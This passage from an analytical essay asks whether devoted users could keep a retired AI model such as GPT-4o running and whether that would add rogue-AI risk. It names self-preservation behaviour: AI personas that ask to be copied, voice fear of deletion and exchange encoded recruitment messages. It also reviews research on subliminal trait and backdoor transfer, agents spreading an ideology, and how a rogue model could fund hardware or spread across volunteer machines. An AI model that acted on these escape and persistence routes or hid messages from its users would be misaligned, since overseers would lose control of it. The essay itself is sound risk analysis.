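According to that update, about half of the accounts she was tracking stopped posting this material after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025. If the saved text were enough to keep a character going, losing one model should have made little difference, so the drop suggests that for many users the model mattered more than the text. But people may have stopped for other reasons, and GPT-4o came back for paying users within days.

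A critic makes a related argument in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a response on a personal website. Lopez regards the character as the agent and the model as little more than the material it runs on. The critic counters that if GPT-4o started most of the cases and other models rarely did, as Lopez's own evidence suggests, then the weights largely determine which characters appear. The critic also doubts that similar vocabulary in unconnected cases shows that the characters are describing something real, since the models learned from much the same text and their users read one another's posts.

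Another reader suggested that a seed may work as a trigger and carry hardly any information, because models already have a latent tendency to produce such characters. One could test this by loading two different spores into one model and one spore into two models, then asking judges who don't know how each pair was made which pair is more alike. Milička and Bednářová say their Sydney texts could help answer nearly the same question, whether personas differ more than models do.

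### Whether text can carry a goal

*Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, applies the biology of parasites to Lopez's cases. It argues that a pattern of information is spreading and that the character is only a symptom of it. A character could be sincerely kind while the pattern behind it harms its users as it spreads. Repeated copying should preserve the features that cause copying, such as requests for continuity, advocacy for AI rights and encouragement to share seeds, while spirals and alchemical symbols should drift or disappear.

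If this is right, a spore that has been passed on many times has been shaped by what makes people pass it on, and may be weak evidence of what training put into GPT-4o. The essay's test is that by late 2026 the characters should have split into distinct types suited to different ways of spreading. If they all still look alike, selection has probably been weak. The author also admits that the comparison with biology could fail for several reasons. For example, users can freely mix pieces of different texts, and developers can replace the models faster than a pattern can adapt to them.

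There is some experimental evidence that one AI system can pass a goal to another in plain text. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, put six AI agents to work on a shared coding project. They gave one agent instructions that contained an ideology and a drive to spread it, and at the end they checked whether the other agents had advocated the ideology in their memory files. A belief in AI supremacy spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. A brief warning in an agent's instructions protected it almost completely.

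So a written goal can survive a move to another model, but that model's training largely determines whether it does. Training offers less protection when a devoted user moves the goal, because he can try several models until one plays the part and has no reason to add a warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that talk of consciousness, persistence and resonance emerged in their prompts whatever the ideology. No devoted users were involved, so this supports the critic's view that the shared vocabulary comes from the models' training.

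### Training an imitation

A user with saved conversations can also fine-tune another model on them, which means continuing its training on a small set of examples. The new model would pick up the phrasing, warmth and flattery, because these are visible in the examples. It is less clear whether it would also pick up traits that the examples don't show.

Cloud and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025 with experiments on what they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. The experimenter tells a "teacher" model, for example, that it loves cats, and asks it to continue lists of numbers. After a filter removes any answer that contains anything but numbers, the experimenter fine-tunes a "student" model on the rest and asks for its favourite animal. Fine-tuning on these numbers alone sometimes makes the student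 name the teacher's favourite far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one test, a Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% without those instructions. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights instead of a small add-on, and they did not find it in Llama 3.1.

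For anyone copying a closed model, the most important condition is starting from the same base model, meaning the network before developers adapt it into an assistant. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that had started from different random weights. Their mathematical explanation is that when teacher and student start from the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs tends, under certain conditions, to move the student's weights in the teacher's direction too. This is not guaranteed when the starting weights differ.

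Later experiments gave mixed results on how strict this condition is. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), Blank and colleagues trained Qwen on numbers from OLMo, and OLMo on numbers from Qwen, and found no transfer in either direction. Qwen named dogs in 10.1% of its answers before training on a dog-loving OLMo's numbers and 5.2% after. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found weak transfer between different models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of the students ended up with a stronger preference than any student in the control group, and the median rise among them was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, only 14% of students exceeded every control, with a median rise of 2.5 points.

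Tang and colleagues got more consistent transfer with another method, in which the teacher supplies its probabilities for every possible next word as the student writes. With this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But it requires a working teacher whose probabilities are accessible, which a supporter with only a folder of old chats doesn't have. Most of the team's detailed experiments used a model with 160 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) leaves closed frontier models, and training across different models, to future work.

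### What a fan-made copy would inherit

GPT-4o and its base model are both closed, so a supporter has to start from another company's model, or from an open-weight OpenAI model that may have little in common with GPT-4o. Present evidence suggests that hidden traits pass only weakly under these conditions, if at all. OpenAI has the original base model and could train a successor from it on GPT-4o's replies, so it is far more likely than any fan to pass on a hidden trait by accident. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that subliminal learning can pass on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger, as well as harmless traits such as a fondness for owls.

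However, the result is less reassuring for conversations than for lists of numbers. Tang and colleagues mention two teams that passed preferences between model families through ordinary prose, even after filtering out the obvious references. A fan would not filter anything, so if GPT-4o had often told him that it feared deletion, his copy would learn to say so too, by imitation.

A copy trained on a user's chats with GPT-4o is less likely to learn a goal that never showed up in them. Companion conversations record how GPT-4o responded when someone wanted comfort, so they contain few examples of how it would act with a bank account or control of a server.

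A fan-made copy could still be misaligned. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning models on a narrow kind of bad behaviour made them misaligned much more broadly. Someone who trains a model on a year of replies that endorsed his delusions might produce something worse than GPT-4o. That misalignment would be new and have little to do with rescuing GPT-4o.

### A companion on a home computer

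Suppose a woman has talked for a year to a GPT-4o character she calls Theo, receiving 50 replies a day of about 100 words each. She now has 18,250 replies, or about 1.8 million words. She writes a description of Theo and a summary of their history, and loads both into an open-weight model small enough for her own computer. Later she fine-tunes the model on the saved replies. Nief and colleagues used 10,000 examples for each of their training sets, so she has enough replies to change how a model talks.

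She may well feel that Theo is back. In *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026), a study of Chinese users who lost their companions during a change in regulation, some people said "still him" after such a move, while others spoke of "a copy" or "a stranger". One user could still talk naturally with the companion about details from earlier conversations. But in one case the companion kept its character and the shared history, yet seemed different because it no longer sent messages unprompted.

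Her computer holds none of GPT-4o's weights, only a record of its replies and an open-weight model that has learned to produce similar ones. Theo's abilities are those of the open-weight model, including its gaps in knowledge and its limits on long tasks. Her year of affectionate chat would not help Theo write a difficult program. Any hidden goals would also come mostly from the open-weight model, or from accidents of her fine-tuning.

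The user now has full control of this Theo. She can switch it off by closing a window, which neither OpenAI nor the company that published the open-weight model can do. If the description contains a wish to be copied, she can read that line and delete it, though she might miss it if part of the text were encoded. Lopez decoded one long exchange between two characters whose users had apparently passed the messages along without being able to read them. In the CivAI update, Lopez quotes a later message from that exchange, which set out a daily posting schedule and roles for recruits.

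If GPT-4o's weights leaked and she could run them, the same description would bring back far more of the original, including abilities and dispositions she had never encountered. She might not recognise it, though, because the leaked weights could be from a 2024 version. The small model trained on her own conversations might sound more like the Theo she remembers.

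## Whether retired models are too weak to matter

Users usually campaign to keep a model when its developer already has a better one to sell. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, much stronger models were in wide use, and anyone could download some of them. A critic can therefore object that such a model could do little harm even if its supporters saved it. In the formula for added risk, *h* would be close to zero, so the supporters' devotion would hardly affect the result.

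The objection that retired models are too weak to matter is a good one in the case of GPT-4o. It is less convincing for later models, because it is based on how a model compares with its rivals, and some dangers may depend on what the model can do, however capable its rivals are.

### The size of the gap

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, combines the results of many tests into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single test can't compare models from different years very well. An old model may score near zero on a hard test and a new one near full marks on an easy test, and neither score shows how far apart the models are. Epoch links them using models in between, which have taken some hard tests and some easy ones, and estimates the difficulty of each test and the capability of each model together.

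The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch sets GPT-5 at 150 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, and places every other model relative to those two, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data. Only the differences between scores are therefore meaningful. Epoch also refits the index as it adds models, which can move old scores by a few points.

| Model | Released | Score | Points above GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
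| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (open weights) | August 2025 | 136.8 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 21 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 | 27 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | July 2026 | 157.3 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 38 |

GPT-5.3 Codex was the strongest model on Epoch's list when GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Epoch's 90% range for GPT-5.3 Codex is 154 to 160, well above the range of 124 to 131 for GPT-4o.

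Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Its other estimate is about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before that. At 14 or 15 points a year, GPT-4o was almost two years behind the frontier when ChatGPT users lost it, and more than two and a half years behind by September.

Retired models may now be falling behind faster. Globaia reports that METR, an independent evaluator, studied Anthropic's models in autumn 2026, including unreleased ones, and found that they had gained about 29 points a year on Anthropic's own version of the index since October 2025, up from about 15. The speed-up was smaller when METR added other companies' models.

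Leading models are usually overtaken quickly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed GPT-4o on Epoch's list 38 days after GPT-4o's release. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the median time at the top since early 2024 has been about seven weeks. Someone who has talked to the same companion for a year has probably spent most of that time with an overtaken model.

The index doesn't cover the version of GPT-4o that many supporters want, the one ChatGPT used in March 2025. The three versions Epoch scored, all from 2024, range from 128.8 to 129.4, so the March 2025 version would probably not score much higher. A high score doesn't guarantee that a model can do a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test in which Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index, failed to meet Epoch's standard for its employees on real tasks from its own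 work. Part of their lead over GPT-4o may therefore make little difference in practice, though the test gives no reason to think GPT-4o would do better.

### What anyone can already download

Whether a retired model is too weak to matter depends on how it compares with the models people can already run without a developer's supervision, as well as with the best closed models. A supporter who obtained GPT-4o's weights would add it to the first group.

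Open-weight models passed GPT-4o some time ago. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, two days before it first withdrew GPT-4o. That newer model scores 8 points higher than GPT-4o and is small enough to run on a good home computer. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scores slightly higher than any closed model had by the end of February.

Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. The two figures don't match exactly, since gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months at the average rate of growth.

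Governments and researchers pay particular attention to the gap in hacking ability between open-weight and closed models. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short tasks and the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks, which put it four to seven months behind. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

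The true lag may be longer, because developers can tune their models to public tests, and some private tests suggest a lag nearly twice as long. But GPT-4o was almost two years behind when it left ChatGPT, so even with that longer lag it would be well behind the open-weight models. If OpenAI agreed to the July coalition's request and published the March 2025 weights, a rogue AI or a criminal would gain very little, because they could already download stronger models.

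### Competing for money and hardware

An economic version of the objection is that retired models are too weak relative to their rivals. A rogue model needs money and computers, and it has to compete for them with people who can use frontier models. Companies and criminals will run the best models they can get, and governments may give friendly hackers access to even better ones. Someone who had GPT-3, a model from 2020, in 2011 could probably have become rich with it, because the alternatives were so primitive. A business built on GPT-3 today would lose its customers to people with the same idea and a better model.

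Suppose a strong model can earn $12 an hour on a certain server, so its owner can afford to pay $10 an hour in rent. A weaker model that earns $6 an hour on the same server would lose $4 an hour at that rent. To break even, it would need cheaper hardware or a job that the stronger model's owner had overlooked.

One reply is that future models may be far cheaper to run and still be capable enough to escape, copy themselves and raise money. This doesn't fully answer the point about competition, because lower running costs help stronger models too. If every model needs a tenth of the hardware, a strong model's owner can still outbid a weak model for hardware.

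The reply is more convincing when the model doesn't pay for its hardware. It might write self-spreading malware and use stolen machines, and then it would only have to get past the people who defend those machines.

The market for AI work gives the economic argument some support. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, describes costs falling sharply once an open model can do a task, while the best closed models move on to more valuable tasks. A model two years behind would be left with work that almost any other model could do cheaply. However, a model several months behind can still do valuable work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had taken Anthropic's annual revenue rate above $65 billion.

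Devoted users change this calculation. In the example, a supporter who gave the weaker model $4 an hour would keep it running indefinitely, even though it could never support itself. Its weakness would make his help more important, which supports premise 3, the claim that users supply something a rogue model would otherwise lack. But he would only be paying for its survival. To spread, the model would need to earn more than each new server cost or find another donor for each one, and its weakness would again be a disadvantage.

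### Attacking systems that others defend

Relative strength also matters when a model attacks computer systems, because the defenders can use AI too. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if the leading closed models are aligned, they have about six months to warn people and prepare for a possible takeover attempt before an open-weight model reaches their level. They would have much longer to prepare for a model that its developer retires after almost two years.

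The argument depends on the stronger models being aligned, but the same essay says nobody currently knows how to align AI. If the strongest models are misaligned too, they are probably a more urgent problem than any retired model.

A strong defender also helps only those who use it. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were public but before users had received them. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Better models existed, but they did not protect users whose browsers had not yet updated.

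People disagree about how often attackers will have this advantage. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, thinks Delangue overstates this because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

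An outdated model could therefore still damage neglected systems. That harm would fall far short of what most people mean by a catastrophe from rogue AI, which would probably require attacks on well-defended systems too.

### Harms that depend on an absolute level

Some biological knowledge may remain dangerous no matter how many stronger models exist. If a model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen, its instructions will still work two years later, and people's immune systems will not have improved. A rogue AI with little money and few copies could use this knowledge to attack or threaten people.

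Governments can also improve defences against biological threats by stockpiling vaccines, monitoring for outbreaks and requiring companies to check orders for synthetic DNA. But these measures take longer than a software update, and developing a stronger AI model does not by itself put them in place.

An Astral Codex Ten essay argues that there would probably be some warning, because AI should make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and governments would react harshly to the first small success. It also notes that attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so there might be no attempted attack between those two points.

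For harms of this kind, pointing out that stronger models are already in wide use can be misleading, because their developers may block users from the dangerous abilities. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* describes how Anthropic did this with Fable 5 in June 2026. When a filter detects a risky request about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the system passes it to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is relying on the same idea as the objection, that an older model can do less harm.

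A copy on a supporter's machine would have no such filter unless he installed one. The fairest comparison is therefore with the strongest model people can run without safeguards, usually an open-weight one.

### A model launched in September 2026

Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, had reached a threshold of significant risk. In September, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its rules for classifying and handling dangerous capabilities. These thresholds are based on what a model can do, and Astra's abilities don't change when a better model outranks it, because its weights stay the same.

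GPT-4o left ChatGPT 21 months after its release. If OpenAI kept Astra as long, it would retire the model in June 2028. At 14 or 15 points a year, the frontier would have risen about 25 points by then, to roughly 192. Astra would look about as outdated as GPT-4o did in February 2026, and its supporters might be campaigning for it in much the same way. But it would still score 167 and still be above the Critical threshold as OpenAI defined it in 2026.

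The objection might still hold in this case, for a different reason. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, they will match Astra between January and April 2027, more than a year before its retirement. A rescued copy of Astra would then be one of many models with similar abilities, and the world would already have suffered the harm such models can do or learned to prevent it.

Governments might also ban such releases, or developers might stop making them. Astral Codex Ten predicts a ban after the first serious incident. A rescued Astra might then be one of the few unguarded models of its strength, and whoever kept it running would add much more to the risk.

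Cybersecurity fits the objection fairly well, because defenders would have 21 months to find and fix the flaws that Astra can exploit. Well-maintained systems in 2028 might resist it easily. A model that passed a biological threshold at launch would not become harmless in this way unless public health defences, which take longer to improve, had caught up.

Premise 4 requires the model to be misaligned as well as to have a dangerous ability. Anthropic rated the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8.

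The figure of 21 months may be too long for current models. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* already labels the model deprecated and recommends GPT-6.2 Astra, although this is the testing company's label and does not mean that OpenAI has retired the model. If OpenAI retired Astra after only six months, the frontier would be about 7 points ahead of it at the usual rate of progress, and open-weight models might not have caught up with Astra's hacking ability. Quicker retirement would leave users less time to become attached, but the models they lost would be closer to the frontier.

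### When the favourite is not an old model

People can lose a model before a better one has replaced it, so a retired model is not necessarily weak. In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its release because someone had found a way round its safeguards. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on Epoch's index, the highest of any model released up to then.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that three days were enough for many people to learn to love the model and miss it. This is weak evidence of the devotion that the argument requires, because he was praising the model's intelligence, expected it back within about two weeks, and made no sacrifice for it. But the episode does show that a model can disappear while it is still among the strongest in the world. This is most likely to happen when somebody discovers a danger after launch, and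 the model is then too new to be dismissed as weak.

GPT-4o's supporters wanted it back even though they had access to GPT-5, which scored 21 points higher on the index. They gave reasons such as trust and style, which the index doesn't measure. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, about a later release, thezvi says that the strongest Claude model is not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and that users may or may not prefer its style. People who want a model for company have even less reason to choose the highest-ranked one.

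People may mostly grow attached to warm, general-purpose models, while developers restrict the most dangerous abilities to a few customers. The most capable models may therefore not be the ones with the most devoted users, which reduces the risk somewhat.

But ordinary models are improving too. In August 2025 Epoch found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched frontier models within a year. If that continued, a home computer could run a model as strong as Astra by September 2027. Its owner might love it for the way it talks and never ask it to do anything difficult.

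## What it costs to run a frontier-scale model without its developer

Someone devoted to a particular model, such as Astra, needs enough hardware to run that model at its original size, even if a home computer could run a different model that is just as strong. The strongest models of any year are too large for an ordinary computer. OpenAI has never said how large GPT-4o is or released its weights, so the best way to estimate the cost is to use open-weight models of about frontier scale. Their sizes are public, and companies and hobbyists have reported what hardware they need.

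### How much memory a model takes

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, on average about three-quarters of an English word. For every token the computer has to read through weights again, so it normally keeps them in fast memory next to its graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work. The memory it needs is roughly

memory in bytes ≈ (*N* × *b* ÷ 8) + (*c* × *w*)

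*N* is the number of parameters (individual weights), and *b* is the number of bits each one takes up. Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. *c* is the number of simultaneous conversations, and *w* is the working memory for each. *w* grows as a conversation gets longer because most models store some intermediate results for every token to avoid processing the whole conversation again. Some newer designs limit this growth. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of the widely used serving software vLLM, most layers in Kimi K3 keep a record of fixed size instead.

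Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by rounding its weights so that each takes fewer bits. Developers usually train models with 16 bits per weight, and rounding to 4 bits cuts the memory for weights by about three-quarters. A 4-bit weight can have only 16 different values, but small groups of weights share a scaling factor that fits those values to the group.

Rounding can make a model perform worse. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3* recommends a 4-bit version of that model because it performs about as well as the 8-bit version, but reports a drop in performance once the text exceeds 64,000 tokens. A companion that sends 50 replies of 100 words a day would write that much in about ten days, so its user would have to replace older messages with a summary to avoid this drop. Developers can prepare a model for rounding while they train it, as Moonshot did in the later stages of training Kimi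 K3, according to Featherless, which hosts open models.

Many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Mistral Large 4 has 128 experts and uses four of them for each token, plus one that it always uses. About 52 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters are active at a time, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. A computer running it still needs enough memory for all the parameters, because the next token may need different experts. Lushbinary's *Self-Host Kimi K2.7 Code* warns that people who overlook this will rent a machine that is far too small.

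A mixture of experts saves time because the processor has to read only the active weights once for each token. Dividing the processor's reading speed by the size of those weights gives a rough upper limit on tokens per second. In the forum thread *Nvidia releases Kimi K2.5 NVFP4! (1T, 591GB)*, one member did this calculation for a model with 32 billion active parameters, which take up 16 GB at 4 bits. A small computer that reads 273 GB a second could produce at most about 17 tokens a second.

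An operator can get around the memory requirement by leaving the experts on a disk and reading them as needed. Morishige ran Kimi K3 this way on one small computer with 121 GiB of memory (*Tried running Kimi K3 2.8T on a single DGX Spark*). The files came to 634.6 GB, or less than 2 bits per parameter, so the rounding was severe. Disks are also much slower than memory, so this method suits occasional questions better than all-day work.

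### A trillion parameters on rented processors

Mistral AI, a French company, published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October 2026. If the model has 1.05 trillion parameters, its weights at 4 bits take up

1,050 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 525 billion bytes, or 525 GB.

The Nvidia A100 and H100, two processors common in data centres, usually have 80 GB of memory each. Seven would hold the weights with 35 GB to spare, but hosting companies typically rent them in machines of eight, which have 640 GB. All the examples on Mistral's page for the model use eight processors.

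Real files are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, because of the scaling factors and because developers leave some parts of a model at higher precision. Nvidia's 4-bit version of Kimi K2.5 has a trillion parameters and takes up 591 GB instead of the predicted 500. It still fits on eight processors, but leaves only 49 GB for conversations.

The formula correctly predicts what Mistral's previous large model needed. At 675 billion parameters, it should take up about 338 GB at 4 bits and 675 GB at 8 bits. According to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, the 4-bit version runs on a single machine with A100s or H100s, while the 8-bit version needs newer processors with more memory.

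The monthly bill is the number of processors times the hourly price of each times 730, the hours in an average month. At an illustrative $2.50 an hour each, eight processors cost $14,600 a month. That is about $31 each for the 472 people who signed the petition for GPT-4o's weights, or 61 cents each for the 23,930 who signed the petition for access.

Some companies charge less. Thunder Compute advertises A100 or H100 hardware from $1.09 an hour, probably for one processor, not a whole machine. If so, eight would cost $6,366 a month, or $13.49 for each of the 472 and 27 cents for each of the 23,930. This is the seller's lowest price, and it doesn't include the work of maintaining the machine. Still, one rich supporter could pay either bill alone, which may be enough for the weak conclusion.

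A club of supporters might also need permission. Mistral's licence lets people run and modify the model, but anyone who offers it to others as a service must get a separate commercial licence.

### How many people can share a machine

The cost per person is misleading if everyone who pays also wants to use the model. If each token of conversation takes up 0.25 MB of working memory and the software keeps the latest 8,000 tokens (about 6,000 words), each conversation needs 2 GB. The 49 GB left over in the example therefore has room for 24 conversations at once.

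Few users need a reply at the same moment. Someone who receives 50 replies of 100 words a day gets about 6,700 tokens. At 20 tokens a second, generating those replies takes about 333 seconds, or 0.4% of the day. If demand at the busiest time is five times the average, about 2% of users are waiting for a reply at once, and a machine that can handle 24 conversations at once can serve roughly 1,200 people.

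472 supporters could share one machine comfortably. If all 23,930 wanted to talk to the model, they would need 20 machines, and the cost per person would rise from 61 cents a month to about $12. At the lower price, it would rise from 27 cents to about $5. A person who only wants conversation can get it from a commercial host for about the same price or less.

The assumed 24 conversations are in line with what engineers have tested on larger machines. vLLM's *Kimi K3* lists settings for 1 to 56 simultaneous requests on 16 of Nvidia's newer GB200 processors, although Kimi K3 is much larger and those tests involved long working sessions. People who want to discuss a whole year of shared history would each need more of a machine's memory, so fewer of them could share it.

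### One copy or a thousand

Keeping a model running is much cheaper than giving it a workforce. A thousand machines like the one in the example would cost $14.6 million a month, or $6.4 million at the lower price. If the 23,930 signers split the bill, each would pay $610 or $266 a month, and most people who sign a petition would not pay that.

| What the money pays for | Processors | Monthly cost at $2.50 an hour | Monthly cost at $1.09 an hour |
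|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion-parameter model on one machine | 8 | $14,600 | $6,400 |
| The same model for 23,930 regular users | 160 | $292,000 | $127,000 |
| One copy of Kimi K3 on H100s | 24 | $43,800 | $19,100 |
| A thousand trillion-parameter copies | 8,000 | $14.6 million | $6.4 million |

However, a single set of weights can do many jobs at once, so each of the 24 conversations could instead be an AI agent with its own task. A thousand agents would then need 42 machines, which cost about $613,000 a month, or $267,000 at the lower price. Agents on long tasks also need more working memory than companions do, so the true figure would be higher, though still far below the cost of a thousand separate machines. Anyone who counts "copies" of a rogue AI should therefore say whether they mean sets of weights or agents at work.

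A model survives as long as one copy of its weights exists. The copy doesn't need to be running, since 525 GB of weights fit on a portable hard disk and somebody can start the model again later. Fans can easily afford this. But most accounts of how a rogue AI could cause a catastrophe involve large numbers of agents, and only a very rich supporter could pay to run those. Biological weapons are a possible exception, because a few agents with dangerous knowledge might be enough.

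A single machine from a supporter could therefore matter a great deal if the model used it to earn money for more machines. The machine in the example costs $20 an hour at the higher price and $8.72 at the lower one. With 24 agents each writing 20 tokens a second, it produces about 1.7 million tokens an hour. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* gives the company's price as $2.10 per million output tokens, so an hour's output would sell for about $3.60. A rogue copy could earn more if customers also paid it to read a lot of text, but selling ordinary AI services from one rented machine would probably lose money.

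The model would have to find work worth much more than the tokens, or steal. At the higher price, the rent divided among 24 agents is only 83 cents an hour each, so a model that could regularly do even badly paid human work without anyone undercutting it would cover its costs. If a model can earn this much, its supporter mainly contributes the first machine.

### Running Kimi K3

Kimi K3, one of the very largest open models, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The formula gives 1,400 GB for its weights at 4 bits, but Spheron, which rents out processors, says the actual files take up 1,561 GB. vLLM's engineers found that the model barely fits on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors and needs at least 16 of the slightly older B200s. The weights alone would fill 20 H100s, so in practice hosting the model on H100s would take three eight-processor machines.

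Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for a service with many users, according to Yotta Labs' *Kimi K3 Hardware Requirements* (2026). Even at $2.50 an hour each, which is probably too low for the newest processors, 64 would cost $116,800 a month. The benefit of strong hardware is speed. On 16 GB300 processors, vLLM measured 118 tokens a second for a single user. This rose to 370 with a small helper model that predicts several tokens ahead for Kimi K3 to check.

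Some people run these models on hardware they own. Weinbach (2025), in *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster*, ran Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters, at 25 tokens a second on four desktop Macs. Geerling, in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio*, prices two of the Macs at $11,699 each and the other two at $8,099 each, or $39,596 in total. Renting eight processors would cost more than buying the Macs after three months at $2.50 an hour each, or after a little over six months at $1.09, though the rented machine could serve far more people.

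Four of the larger Macs can also run Kimi K3. MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI applications, describes a cluster that generated 14.7 tokens a second. The cluster took about four hours to build a web application that a cloud service built in 15 minutes, partly because the Macs were slow to process long instructions.

A hobbyist on Nvidia's developer forum, ciprianveg, describes joining his eight small Nvidia computers to his brother's eight in *Full Kimi K3 running on 16x GB10 cluster*. He found that early tests had shown higher speeds because the model was repeating itself, which made its next words easy for the helper model to guess. In real use it generated about 15 tokens a second at the start of a task and 8 or 9 once it had 64,000 tokens of text to process, which he concluded was too slow for the long programming jobs he had in mind. After further tuning, he measured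 21 tokens a second, falling to 11 at 120,000 tokens, and began to find the model usable.

These speeds are good enough for a companion. Nine tokens a second is about 400 words a minute, which is faster than most people read. The wait before a reply is a bigger problem. The cluster took 78 seconds to start replying when it had to process 64,000 tokens from scratch. Software can avoid much of this delay by saving the results of processing earlier text, as long as that text hasn't changed.

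Another forum member put the power consumption of such a cluster at barely over 2,000 watts. That comes to roughly 1,460 kilowatt-hours a month, or about $220 at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. A supporter who has bought the machines can thus keep a very large model running for less than many people spend each month on a car.

### Skill as a barrier

One sceptic about self-sustaining rogue AI says that hosting Kimi K3 is difficult enough to make someone slightly famous online for a few weeks. He adds that it is expensive for anyone without the economies of scale of a large operation, and that the biggest models keep getting bigger. The forum thread supports him on the difficulty. Other members congratulated ciprianveg, and one wrote that he knew of nobody else who had shown how to run the model on those computers.

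This kind of difficulty tends not to last, though. ciprianveg published his software, so the next person can start from a working version. The job is easier still on rented hardware, because vLLM provides a ready-made package and a single command to start the model. AI also supplies some of the skill. The builder in *GLM-5.2 on a 4× GB10 cluster* removed 15% of GLM-5.2's experts and got it to write about 22 tokens a second on four small computers, and estimated that Claude had done 90% of the work.

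A devoted user without technical training may soon be able to ask one AI model to set up another. This makes helping easier, so premise 2 becomes more plausible. But premise 3 becomes less plausible, because a model that can guide a beginner through the installation can probably do most of it alone once it has access to a machine.

### Spreading a model across volunteers' homes

Supporters who can't afford a large machine could each contribute a home computer. Volunteers already do something similar for scientific projects, but those projects usually split their work into pieces that computers can finish separately. A language model is harder to divide because each token has to pass through its layers in order. If the layers are on different computers, every token has to travel between them before the next one can start.

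Petals, a system that researchers released in 2022, showed that this can work over the internet. It ran BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters, on consumer graphics cards at about one token a second. Petals' developers later reported up to six tokens a second for Llama 2, which has 70 billion. Both models are a small fraction of the size of Kimi K3 and much weaker than today's frontier models.

Supporters running Kimi K3 on gaming cards with 24 GB of memory would need 66 cards for the weights alone. If each step between homes took a twentieth of a second, one token would take 3.3 seconds, and a 100-word reply would take more than seven minutes. A helper model could shorten the wait by drafting tokens for Kimi K3 to check. vLLM found that Kimi K3 accepted about 2.6 tokens per check in creative writing, which would reduce the wait to just under three minutes.

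A slow connection between computers slows the model down even when they are side by side. Weinbach's Macs generated only 5 tokens a second over an ordinary connection, and five times as many after Apple released a faster way to link them.

A volunteer network would be better at serving many people slowly than one person quickly, because different conversations can be at different points along the chain of computers. If the model sends 32 kB between computers for each token, a home connection that uploads 2.5 MB a second can pass on nearly 80 tokens a second across all conversations. That would suit a rogue AI running many agents that can tolerate delays better than someone waiting for her AI companion to answer.

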